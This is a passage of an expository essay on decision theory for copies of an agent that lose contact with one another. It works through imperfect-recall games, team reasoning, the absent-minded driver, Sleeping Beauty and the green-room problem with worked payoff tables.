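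Staying safe in this way can leave requests unpaid even when the fund has enough money for them. Suppose that one afternoon East receives eight requests for 10 and West receives one. The fund could cover all 90, but East has to stop after five payments, so only 60 gets paid and 40 stays in the fund. Other limits would do better that afternoon but worse on others. In the table, every request is for 10.

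| Limits (East / West) | Paid if East needs 80 and West 10 | Paid if East needs 10 and West 80 | Paid if both need 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 / 20 | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| 100 / 0 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 100 / 100 | 90 | 90 | 160 (60 overspent) |

No cleverer rule avoids this trade-off. Let *a* be the most that East would ever spend in an afternoon and *b* the most that West would. If any requests at East can coincide with any requests at West, both copies may reach their maximum on the same day, so the fund is safe only if *a* + *b* is at most 100. Paying everyone on both of the uneven afternoons would require *a* and *b* to be at least 80 each. (Which limits are best depends on how likely each afternoon is, a question for the next section.)

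More copies make the problem worse. None of the bank's five servers can pay out $30, even while the bank still has the full $100.

The copies can reduce this drawback by adjusting their limits to recent demand while the link still works. The copy giving up part of its share has to lower its limit before the other raises its own. If East wants to pass 10 to West, it should first lower its own limit to 40 and then tell West to raise its limit to 60. If that message gets lost, the limits add up to 90 and neither copy can spend the remaining 10. If West raised its limit first, a lost message could leave the limits adding up to 110, which is more than the 100 they share.

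Limits also matter less when there is plenty to share. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline that can safely rely on old information to sell seats when a plane is nearly empty, but needs more accurate information as the plane fills up. If the fund held 1,000 and neither office received requests for more than 100 in an afternoon, a limit of 500 for each office would not block any requests.

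Sometimes it is better to accept the risk of a conflict. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention online shops that take an order without checking that the item is still in stock, and send the customer an apology and a coupon if it isn't. (The section on renewed contact covers such repairs.) The fund could do something similar if it had an overdraft. Suppose going 60 short for a night costs a small fee, while an applicant the fund turns away may lose her home. The agent might then set both limits at 100 and accept an occasional overdraft.

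## What is the best strategy for copies that cannot talk?

The agent has to set its limits before noon, when it doesn't yet know how much each office will need. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that East will need 80 and West 10, a 20 per cent chance that East will need 10 and West 80, and a 20 per cent chance that both will need 80. With limits of 50 each, the offices would pay out 68 in total on average. With limits of 80 for East and 20 for West, they would pay out 80, and no other limits that rule out overspending give a higher average.

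A policy is *ex ante optimal* if no other policy has a higher average payoff, as judged before the partition. For spending limits, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find such a policy. Finding one is harder when the copies see different evidence and have to act on it together.

### One player who forgets

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At each node, the agent chooses a branch or one is selected at random, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete course of events, ending in a payoff. Nodes that the agent can't tell apart when it acts form an *information set*, and a policy must give the same instruction at all of them. For separated copies, an information set contains every node at which a particular copy has a particular local history. East's information set "request for 80" therefore includes both the afternoon when West also has a request and the afternoon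 when West has none.

One can treat East and West as two players or as one. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat copies of this kind as one player with *imperfect recall*, which means that the player lacks information at one decision that it had at another. If East's decision comes before West's in the tree, then at West's decision the player no longer knows what request East received or whether East paid. The tree is the same as for an undivided agent that makes East's decision, forgets it and then makes West's, even though neither copy has forgotten anything.

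The average payoff of a policy μ is

U(μ) = Σ P(z | μ) u(z),

where the sum covers every possible ending z, u(z) is the payoff there, and P(z | μ) multiplies the probabilities of all the branches that lead to z. An ex ante optimal policy makes U as large as possible.

If each copy can tell its own situation from the others', no path passes through the same information set twice. U then changes linearly as the agent shifts probability from one action to another at any one information set, so the agent can put all of that probability on the better action without lowering U. Some optimal policy therefore doesn't randomize. This can fail when copies don't know which copy they are, because a path can then pass through one information set several times, as in the absent-minded driver problem, discussed in the next section.

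### When each copy does its best

After the split, each copy controls only its own choices. In a *multiselves equilibrium*, no copy can raise the average payoff by changing what it does at one information set while the rest of the policy stays the same. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as treating a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently on the player's behalf.

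Every ex ante optimal policy is a multiselves equilibrium, since a change that helped at one information set would make the whole policy better. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, show how large the gap can be with a game in which each copy picks "high" or "low":

| | West picks high | West picks low |
|---|---|---|
| East picks high | λ, λ | 0, 0 |
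| East picks low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both pick low, each gets 1, and a copy that switched to high alone would get 0. Both picking low is therefore an equilibrium, even though both picking high would yield λ. Because λ has no upper limit, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

A larger λ also makes the bad equilibrium more fragile. East does better by picking low only if the chance that West picks high is below 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 1,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that West picks high makes high the better choice for East.

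A copy that considers departing from the policy has to assume something about what the other copies in its information set will do. Suppose two unlabelled copies can each press a button, the agent gains 1 only if both press, and the policy is that neither presses. A copy that follows causal decision theory assumes that the other won't press even if it does, so it sees nothing to gain by pressing. A copy that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as the choice of both, so it presses. The policy is therefore a causal equilibrium but not an evidential one. Every optimal policy is an equilibrium of both kinds, and the two kinds coincide when copies can tell themselves apart.

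### Two sites and two tests

Copies can also do badly when each uses its own evidence sensibly. Suppose East and West each send a crew to one of two sites to drill a well. Only one site is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Drilling takes both crews, so the agent earns 10 if both go to the good site, 6 if both go to the other, and nothing if they go to different sites. Each copy has run a test that points to the good site 80 per cent of the time, and the tests err independently.

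If each copy follows its own test:

- both tests are right 64 per cent of the time, and the agent earns 10
- both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and the agent earns 6
- they disagree 32 per cent of the time, and the agent earns nothing.

Following the tests earns 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 6 = 6.64 on average. If the agent had decided before the split to send both crews to site 1 whatever the tests showed, it would earn 10 half the time and 6 half the time, or 8 on average. Compared with that plan, following the tests gains 1.20 on average from cases where the tests agree and loses 2.56 from cases where they disagree.

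A copy can go to site 1, go to site 2, follow its test or do the opposite of what the test suggests. The average payoffs for every pair of policies are:

| | West: site 1 | West: site 2 | West: follow test | West: do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East: site 1 | 8 | 0 | 4.60 | 3.40 |
| East: site 2 | 0 | 8 | 4.60 | 3.40 |
| East: follow test | 4.60 | 4.60 | 6.64 | 2.56 |
| East: do the opposite | 3.40 | 3.40 | 2.56 | 4.24 |

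All four pairs on the diagonal are equilibria, because each is the highest figure in its row and its column. They remain equilibria after the copies see their test results. Suppose East's test points to site 2. If West follows its own test, East can expect 6.64 from site 2 and 2.56 from site 1. If West always goes to site 1, East can expect 6.80 from site 1 and nothing from site 2. Even doing the opposite of the tests is an equilibrium, because if only one copy switched to following its test, the two would usually go to different sites.

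Without contact, the copies therefore do best by ignoring their evidence. More accurate tests would change this. If each test is right with probability *q*, following the tests earns 10*q*² + 6(1 − *q*)², which exceeds 8 when *q* is above about 0.89.

If the copies could talk, they would compare results and go to the site both tests pointed to. If the tests disagreed, they would pick either site together, which earns 8 on average. Overall, they would earn an average of 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 6 + 0.32 × 8 = 9.2. A single message would be enough, because if East sent West its result and both followed it, they would earn the same average, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. An agent that expects to lose contact would therefore do better to arrange one test that both copies can read than to give each copy a test that the other can't read.

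### Random numbers drawn before the split

Copies have a reason to be unpredictable when an opponent can guess their policy. Tewolde and colleagues describe a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice, so she is like two copies that can't talk. The shot works only if the choices match, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the side.

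Count a goal as 1 and anything else as 0, and suppose the goalkeeper knows her policy but can't see any coins she tosses.

| How she chooses | Choices match | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Always | 0% |
| A separate coin toss each time | 50% | 25% |
| One coin tossed beforehand and remembered both times | Always | 50% |

Without a shared coin, she can't guarantee more than 25 per cent, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. Against a goalkeeper who dives at random, she does best by always shooting to the same side, which scores half the time. But a goalkeeper who expects that will dive to that side every time. With a shared coin, she can guarantee more than 25 per cent, and the game has a Nash equilibrium.

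Tewolde and colleagues set this solution aside because it requires remembering the coin, and their footballer has no memory. Separated copies can remember it because they share a past. The agent can toss a few thousand coins before noon and give both copies the list. If the copies keep the list secret and use the same entry for the same decision, each can predict the other perfectly, and an outsider can't predict either of them. They can match entries to decisions by clock time or by applicants' names.

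When the copies face only chance, a shared list can't raise their average payoff. If they choose at random among several joint policies, their average payoff is the average for those policies, which can't exceed that of the best one. If they used a shared coin to choose between the two drilling sites, they would still earn 8, though the villagers near site 2 might consider it fairer.

Separate random choices have a different use. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation program on many phones, which can't contact its developers until the end of the day. The developers want to learn what people like. If every copy followed the same rule without randomness, all the users would see the same content and the developers would learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. (Numbered phones could instead divide the content among themselves, as labelled copies divide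 tasks.)

### What contact is worth

Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as the best average payoff a forgetful player could get with perfect memory, divided by the best it can get without it. For separated copies, this ratio measures how much they would gain if each copy learned everything that the copies acting before it knew and did. In the drilling example, it is 9.2/8 = 1.15.

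The ratio has no upper limit. In one of their examples, chance picks one of *n* actions and a player, Dory, has to repeat it twice. She has just seen the action when she first repeats it, but has forgotten it by the second time. With perfect memory she always succeeds, and without it she succeeds one time in *n*. If East alone saw a random four-digit code that both copies had to enter, West would have one chance in 10,000 of entering it correctly.

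However, the ratio is exactly 1 if nothing depends on chance and the copies can tell themselves apart, because the agent can work out everything that will happen before the split and give each copy its part. If chance plays a role, Berker and colleagues' results imply that the ratio for such copies can't exceed the number of possible chance outcomes. The ratio can be well below this limit. The drilling example has eight possible outcomes (two possible good sites and two results for each test), but contact adds only 15 per cent.

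Contact can also do harm when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment robot, Bobble, that offers Alice a free trial before she decides whether to invest. Bobble would like to steal her money, but it can't remember whether the trial is over, and attempting theft during the trial would reveal its intentions. It therefore behaves, Alice trusts it, and both profit. With perfect memory, Bobble would behave during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice would foresee this and refuse to invest, leaving both worse off.

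If no one else is involved, extra information can't lower the best achievable payoff, because the copies can ignore it, but it can create new equilibria. In another of the examples, a forgetful player has only one equilibrium, which is optimal and has a payoff of 1. Perfect memory adds a second equilibrium with a payoff of almost zero.

An agent that expects a weak link between its copies might want to plan which few facts they should share. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the most valuable pieces of memory to restore is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast in every case). The problem stays NP-hard even if the planner can look up the best payoff for any choice it considers.

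### How hard is the best policy to find?

In the drilling example, the agent compared sixteen pairs of policies, but the number of pairs grows very fast as the copies make more observations. A copy that makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two actions has 1,024 possible local histories and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. With contact, the agent could find the best pair of actions for each combination of observations separately. Without it, East's best action after one local history depends on what West would do after every history West might have.

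A single player with perfect recall can find an optimal policy in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. Tewolde and colleagues collect the corresponding results for a single player with imperfect recall.

| What the agent wants | How hard it is | What this means for planning |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether any policy reaches an exact target | ∃ℝ-complete | The best policy may involve irrational probabilities that no one can write out in full |
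| To know this to within a fixed margin | NP-complete | Accepting slightly less than the best doesn't make the hardest cases easy |
| An equilibrium of the evidential kind | Polynomial time for moderate precision, PLS-complete for very high precision | If each decision has few options, the agent can find a policy that no change at one information set improves much |
| An equilibrium of the causal kind | Polynomial time for moderate precision, CLS-complete for very high precision | This is the easiest goal, but it guarantees the least |

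A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. An ∃ℝ-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a task at least as hard as any problem in NP. PLS and CLS contain problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly improving a candidate solution, though this may take an enormous number of steps.

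The problem remains difficult even with labels. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the player never visits the same information set twice, has only two options at each, and finishes within four steps.

These results describe the worst cases, and many problems are easier. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tried eight methods on 61 problems, some with more than 20 million nodes. A commercial solver that guarantees the optimum finished on 28 per cent of them. Methods that start with a random policy and repeatedly improve it finished on 72 to 98 per cent. In the cases reported in detail where the solver finished, these methods also found the optimum. But on one problem with 42,000 nodes, the solver found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while the other methods typically reached no more than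 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which the methods that improve a random policy stop arbitrarily far below the optimum.

An agent can reduce this risk by searching from many starting points and keeping the best result. It should do this before the split. If East and West each ran such a search in the afternoon, one might settle on site 1 and the other on site 2, since the two sites are equally good when both copies choose the same one. Starting both searches from the same random numbers would prevent this.

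The tree lists every possible course of events, so it may be far larger than a description of the situation. Bernstein and colleagues measured difficulty against the size of the description, for plans with fewer steps than the situation has states. Planning for one agent that sees everything relevant takes polynomial time. If the agent has only a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time. Bernstein's group proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete for two agents with separate views, even if their combined observations would reveal everything. No polynomial-time method exists for such problems, whether or not P equals NP. The worst-case time probably grows doubly exponentially, as 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially.

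The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. Each agent learns one position on the board and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their two tiles couldn't both belong to a correct tiling, for example because neighbouring tiles don't match or because the agents named different tiles for the same position. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit. Without contact, each has to be ready for any position the other might have, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole board. For a board with about a million positions along each side, 20 binary digits are enough to give the size, but the agents have to plan more than a trillion tiles.

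*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the agents' lack of a common belief state, meaning a shared estimate of how likely each situation is. If a channel made every observation public, the agents would share this estimate, and their problem would reduce to a single agent's. For plans with no final step, it is undecidable whether a good enough joint policy exists, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

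An agent can often avoid the worst cases by choosing its tasks carefully. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time. They study cases in which one agent's actions don't affect what happens to the other or what it observes, and in which the agents have a definite goal. Their two algorithms find optimal plans for useful classes of goal-directed problems in polynomial time. An agent that is about to split may therefore do better to give its copies separate jobs in separate places than a slightly better joint project whose best policy it can't find.

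### Why aim for the joint optimum?

Even a copy that knows the best joint policy needs a reason to follow its part. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) points out that standard game theory can't recommend picking high in the game with payoffs λ and 1, though high seems the obvious choice and nearly everyone picks it in experiments. Under the theory, each player should pick high if it expects the other to pick high, and low if it expects the other to pick low. The players' rationality, and their common knowledge of it, therefore don't favour either choice.

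Caring about each other doesn't help the copies choose. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, consider players who count each other's payoffs as well as their own, in any proportion. Both players always get the same payoff in this game, so the weighted averages equal the original payoffs. Gold and Colman also reject the argument that East should pick high because it is the better bet if West's choice is a coin toss. If that argument worked, West could use it too and would certainly pick high, which contradicts the coin-toss assumption.

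According to Gold, Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed the theory of *team reasoning* to explain such cases. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination of actions and carries out their own part. Gold and Sugden set the reasoning out in steps, which for East run:

1. East is a member of the team.
2. It is common knowledge in the team that every member identifies with it, which means treating the team as a single agent with a single objective.
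3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the value of U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that the joint plan A gives a higher U than any other.
5. Therefore East should do its part in A.

Exact copies with the same evidence can reach high more simply, because they are bound to choose alike. Team reasoning is more useful when the copies have different evidence or different jobs. In the drilling example, it rules out following the tests, because that earns less than sending both crews to an agreed site. But premise 4 fails, since sending both crews to site 1 is as good a plan as sending both to site 2. So the agent has to pick a site before the split, or the copies have to rely on a focal point, such as the lower number.

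Premise 2 is the most disputed. Bacharach thought that whether people identify with a group depends on psychology, particularly on how they frame the problem. Gold and Colman see large and probably insurmountable obstacles to proving that rationality requires group identification, and think moral arguments are more promising. Separated copies have an advantage over strangers because before noon they were one agent with one objective. Planning for both offices was then ordinary individual planning, so premises 2 and 3 were true without any special loyalty. Either premise can become false if the copies drift, or if one of them decides to regard itself as a separate agent.

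If the agent only ever cared about its own money, its copies may never satisfy these premises. Team reasoning would support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but selfish copies would first have to adopt their combined payoff as an aim.

Bacharach also developed a version of the theory for teams in which some members may not reason as a team. How much that possibility matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent told both copies to drill at site 1, but there is some chance that West has lost the instruction and will follow its own test. If East's test points to site 1, East should drill there regardless. If it points to site 2, East should still drill at site 1 unless the chance that West has lost the instruction is above 62.5 per cent.

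## Should a copy keep to the shared plan after learning something new?

In the drilling example, a test that pointed to site 2 gave East no reason to leave the agreed site as long as West was likely to be there. In other cases, new evidence seems to give a copy a reason to break the plan. A copy can want exactly what the agent wanted, weigh its evidence correctly and expect the others to decide as it does, and still conclude that it should do what the agent had ruled out. The other copies then reach the same conclusion.

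### Twenty copies in green and red rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, published a case of this kind in 2009. His post and the replies to it appear in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* An agent goes to sleep and wakes as twenty copies, each in its own room. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. (The "coin" is really a binary digit of π that the agent has never looked up.)

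The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if every copy asked says yes. Each copy cares equally about all twenty copies.

| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 × $1 | 2 × −$3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 × $1 | 18 × −$3 | −$52 |

Before the experiment, the deal is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to say no.

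A copy wakes in a green room. Eighteen copies see green after heads and two after tails, so the copy becomes 90 per cent sure of heads. It expects the other copies in green rooms to answer as it does. The deal now seems worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60, so it says yes. The others in green rooms do the same, and the agent loses $20 on average, as it calculated beforehand.

The copies' aims have not changed, and the copies are not selfish like those in the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky shows that the conflict doesn't depend on caring about people either. Suppose the agent wants only paperclips, and the deal creates one if the coin lands heads and destroys three if it lands tails. The deal's expected value is −1 paperclip when calculated beforehand, but +0.6 when calculated by a copy in a green room.

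If the copies cared only about themselves, there would be no puzzle. A selfish copy in a green room gains $1 from the deal however the coin landed, so it has a good reason to say yes. Its disagreement with the plan is an ordinary conflict of interest.

### Psy-Kosh's marbles

A reader called Psy-Kosh replied with a version that needs no copies. Twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. The experimenter has one bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another with 2 green and 18 red, and flips a coin to choose between them. Each person draws one marble from the chosen bucket, without replacement, and looks at it privately. Everyone with a green marble then gets the same offer as before.

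The figures are again −$20 before the draw and +$5.60 for someone holding a green marble. Yudkowsky had suggested that agents should not treat waking in a green room as evidence about the coin. But he agreed that the two problems look equivalent, and that anyone who draws a green marble should be 90 per cent sure that the bucket is mostly green. Since twenty ordinary people can face the same conflict, it is hard to attribute it to being copied.

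The 90 per cent belief in heads is correct. If everyone with a green marble could bet privately on heads, nine in ten of those bets would win over many repetitions. The deal is different because only those who see green decide whether it goes ahead, and somebody always sees green. The rule "say yes if you see green" therefore makes the deal go ahead after tails as well as heads, even though it seems to respond to the evidence.

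Several readers pointed out that the calculation would be right if each copy in a green room decided on a separate deal for all twenty. After heads there would be 18 deals worth $12 each, and after tails 2 deals costing $52 each. Accepting would then be worth 0.5 × 216 − 0.5 × 104 = +$56 beforehand, so the agent would want its copies to accept. The 90 per cent figure gives heads extra weight because more copies see green after heads. That weighting is appropriate if each copy brings about its own deal, but here there is one deal however many copies agree to it.

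A copy can keep to the shared plan and still act on new information. If every copy could calculate the digit of π, the best policy would be to say yes after heads and no after tails, which is worth 0.5 × 12 = +$6. All the copies in green rooms would get the same answer, so the deal would go ahead only when it was profitable. Room color doesn't help because no response to it can make the deal go ahead after heads but not after tails.

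The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility. A copy in a green room would be responsible for an eighteenth of the result after heads and half of it after tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2 to each copy, so they all refuse. Dividing the result among the deciding copies exactly cancels the extra weight on heads. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", and the division looks contrived because any one copy could stop the whole deal by saying no.

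### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already found a similar conflict in a problem with a single decision-maker. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Two copies without labels would be in his position if the second started running only when the first passed the job on.

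If the driver can't randomize, his best plan is to continue at every junction, which gets him to the motel and earns 1. But once he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now would earn 0 or 4, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. But a driver who exits at junctions can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first, where he should continue.

Randomizing improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his average payoff is

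*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second two-thirds as often, so at a junction he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders, and chooses a new probability *q* for this junction and any later one. His expected payoff is

0.6[*q*² + 4*q*(1 − *q*)] + 0.4[*q* + 4(1 − *q*)].

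Keeping to the plan (*q* = 2/3) gives 1.6, while *q* = 1/3 gives 1.8, the highest possible. So he decides to continue only a third of the time. But he reasons the same way at every junction, so he earns 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he would have earned by keeping to the plan.

He has learned nothing unexpected, since he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. His reasoning goes wrong because his 40 per cent chance of being at the second junction assumes that he followed the old plan at the first. If he had continued there only a third of the time, he would be less likely to be at the second junction now. Piccione and Rubinstein find that exiting with probability 5/9 is the only plan he would never want to revise in this way. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, so a driver who accepts only a plan he would never want to revise does worse than one who follows the best plan without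 reviewing it.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver can choose only what to do at the junction where he is, and must take his behavior at the other as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, which makes the probability that he is now at the first one 0.6. Exiting earns 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing earns 2 on average from the first junction and 1 from the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

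In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think of a change of mind as a single event. If he changes his mind at one junction, he will probably do so at the other, because his situation there will be identical. They accept that the paradox disappears under various assumptions, but see no compelling reason to adopt any particular one. This is again the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, applied here to two decisions by the same man.

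### Beliefs that fit a way of deciding

The driver's answer depends on how likely he thinks he is to be at each junction, and on whether he treats his choice as settling both decisions. Philosophers usually discuss the first question through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and what happens next depends on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, but if it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

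*Thirders* answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. *Halvers* answer 1/2, because she was sure to wake whichever way the coin landed. Tewolde and colleagues generalize both rules to an agent that follows a policy μ and is in an information set *I*, the group of situations it can't tell apart.

- *Generalized thirding* gives each situation *h* in *I* the probability P(*h* | μ)/Fr(*I* | μ), where Fr is the average number of times the agent will be in *I*.
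- *Generalized double halving* gives each complete course of events *z* that passes through *I* the probability P(*z* | μ)/P(*I* | μ), where P(*I* | μ) is the chance that the agent will be in *I* at least once.

Thirding therefore gives more weight to outcomes in which the situation comes up often, while double halving only rules out those in which it never comes up. For a copy that wakes in a green room, thirding puts the probability of heads at 90 per cent. Double halving leaves it at 50 per cent, because some copy wakes in a green room whether the coin lands heads or tails.

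According to Tewolde and colleagues, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for both causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with double halving. The other two combinations have no such guarantee, and in the driver's case neither gives the best plan. The table shows how often he continues under each, and what he earns on average.

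| Belief rule | Causal: the other decision is fixed | Evidential: this choice settles both |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 67%, earning 1.33 | 53%, earning 1.28 |
| Double halving | 74%, earning 1.32 | 67%, earning 1.33 |

An evidential thirder gives extra weight to journeys that pass both junctions and also counts his choice as made at both. A reader of *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Wei Dai, 2009) calls this double counting, since such a journey involves two decisions but has only one payoff. A causal halver makes the opposite mistake by giving those journeys too little weight.

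The copies in the green rooms went wrong by combining a credence of 90 per cent with the assumption that they would all answer alike. Causal decision theory with thirding can also go wrong there. If a copy expects the others to say no, its own answer makes no difference, so it has no reason to say yes. If it expects them to say yes, saying yes itself seems to gain $5.60. Everyone saying no and everyone saying yes are therefore both equilibria, and the second loses $20 on average.

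Evidential decision theory with double halving gives the right answer in the green rooms. The copy stays at 50 per cent, treats its answer as everyone's, calculates an expected payoff of −$20 and says no. In the marble version, though, the copy has to look at a green marble and still think the bucket is as likely to be mostly red as mostly green. Someone who believed that would turn down private bets on heads that win nine times in ten.

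Thirding is also the better guide when each decision has its own stakes. Aumann, Hart and Perry show this in *The Forgetful Passenger* with a car that is equally likely to exit or continue at each junction. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the journey ends beyond the second junction. At the start, the chance of that is one in four, so a ticket is worth only $25. But a passenger who can't tell the junctions apart, and who buys a ticket at every one, makes $5 on average. Tickets bought at the second junction win half the time, which more than makes up for the average loss on those bought at the first.

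Some philosophers think that the choice of belief rule settles the driver's case. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that there is no paradox for halvers. Piccione and Rubinstein had maintained that the puzzle arises under either rule, and by their method it does. A halver who planned to continue two-thirds of the time assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction. If he keeps that belief fixed while choosing a new probability of continuing at this junction and any later one, he will want to continue only about 42 per cent of the time. The conflict with his plan disappears if he assumes the new probability also applied at any earlier junction.

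### Choosing a policy without asking which copy one is

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which McAllister set out, the driver doesn't have to work out which junction he is at. At each junction, he works out which instruction would earn the most on average over the whole journey, and follows it. The answer is the same each time, to continue with probability 2/3. Wei Dai asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't simply tell the driver to remember or recalculate his plan. Their test can approve several plans, only one of which is the best. If the driver can't randomize, it approves none, even though always continuing is better than always exiting.

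An updateless copy in a green room compares the policy of saying yes in green rooms, worth −$20, with the policy of saying no, worth $0, and says no. It doesn't need to estimate how likely heads is now. This didn't satisfy one participant in the discussion of Dai's post, who thought a good theory should also make sense of the driver's beliefs.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that copies can make decisions without self-locating probabilities. He relies on what everyone accepts: the chance of each outcome as judged from outside, what the copies want, and the fact that they are identical. His first principle is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Two further principles extend the results to copies that never had a common original and to selfish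 copies.

The answer then depends on what the copies value. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, makes one copy if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, and offers each copy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a copy pay for the coupon?

- If the copies care about their total winnings, a price of *x* is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so they should pay up to 67p.
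- If they care about the average winnings per copy, it is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so they should pay up to 50p.

One would expect these prices from a thirder and a halver, but Armstrong derives both while keeping the coin's probability at 50 per cent throughout. In the green-room case, twenty copies exist however the coin lands, so saying no is the better choice whether one counts the total or the average.

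His theory also covers copies that have begun to differ. A *linking* is a restriction on which joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". It is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they would choose the same thing even if they both believed it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would do the same, then picks the best option given those linkings.

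Suppose each copy in the coupon case cares about the total, but has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because it likes the color. The copies can still count on deciding alike when the price is below about 67p or above about 72p, but not in between. Copies that have drifted would also need answers to two questions Armstrong leaves open: how copies with different aims should divide what they gain by cooperating, and what they should do when their decisions are likely, but not certain, to be linked.

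Following the earlier policy can also be much harder to accept than it is in the green rooms. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it asks for $100. After heads, it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100, yet it is still the right choice under updateless decision theory. *SUDT*, which sets out a simple version of the theory, argues that Psy-Kosh's problem is of this type. More people would refuse the deal in the green rooms than would pay the predictor, perhaps because a copy in a green room might still be in the outcome that the plan protects against, whereas someone who has seen tails knows that the $10,000 will never come.

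### Updating and accepting the loss

Anthony DiGiovanni defends copies that use the 90 per cent and treat their choice as everyone's. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) answers the common charge that this combination "doesn't work". The evidence for the charge includes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which guarantee that Sleeping Beauty loses money. With a margin of $1 built into each bet, they are:

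| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered at each awakening | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 on average, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. She also knows that if she takes the second bet, she takes it at every awakening. By her calculation, the second bet is worth (1/3) × −19 + (2/3) × 12, or about $1.67, so she takes that too. Together, the two bets lose her $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

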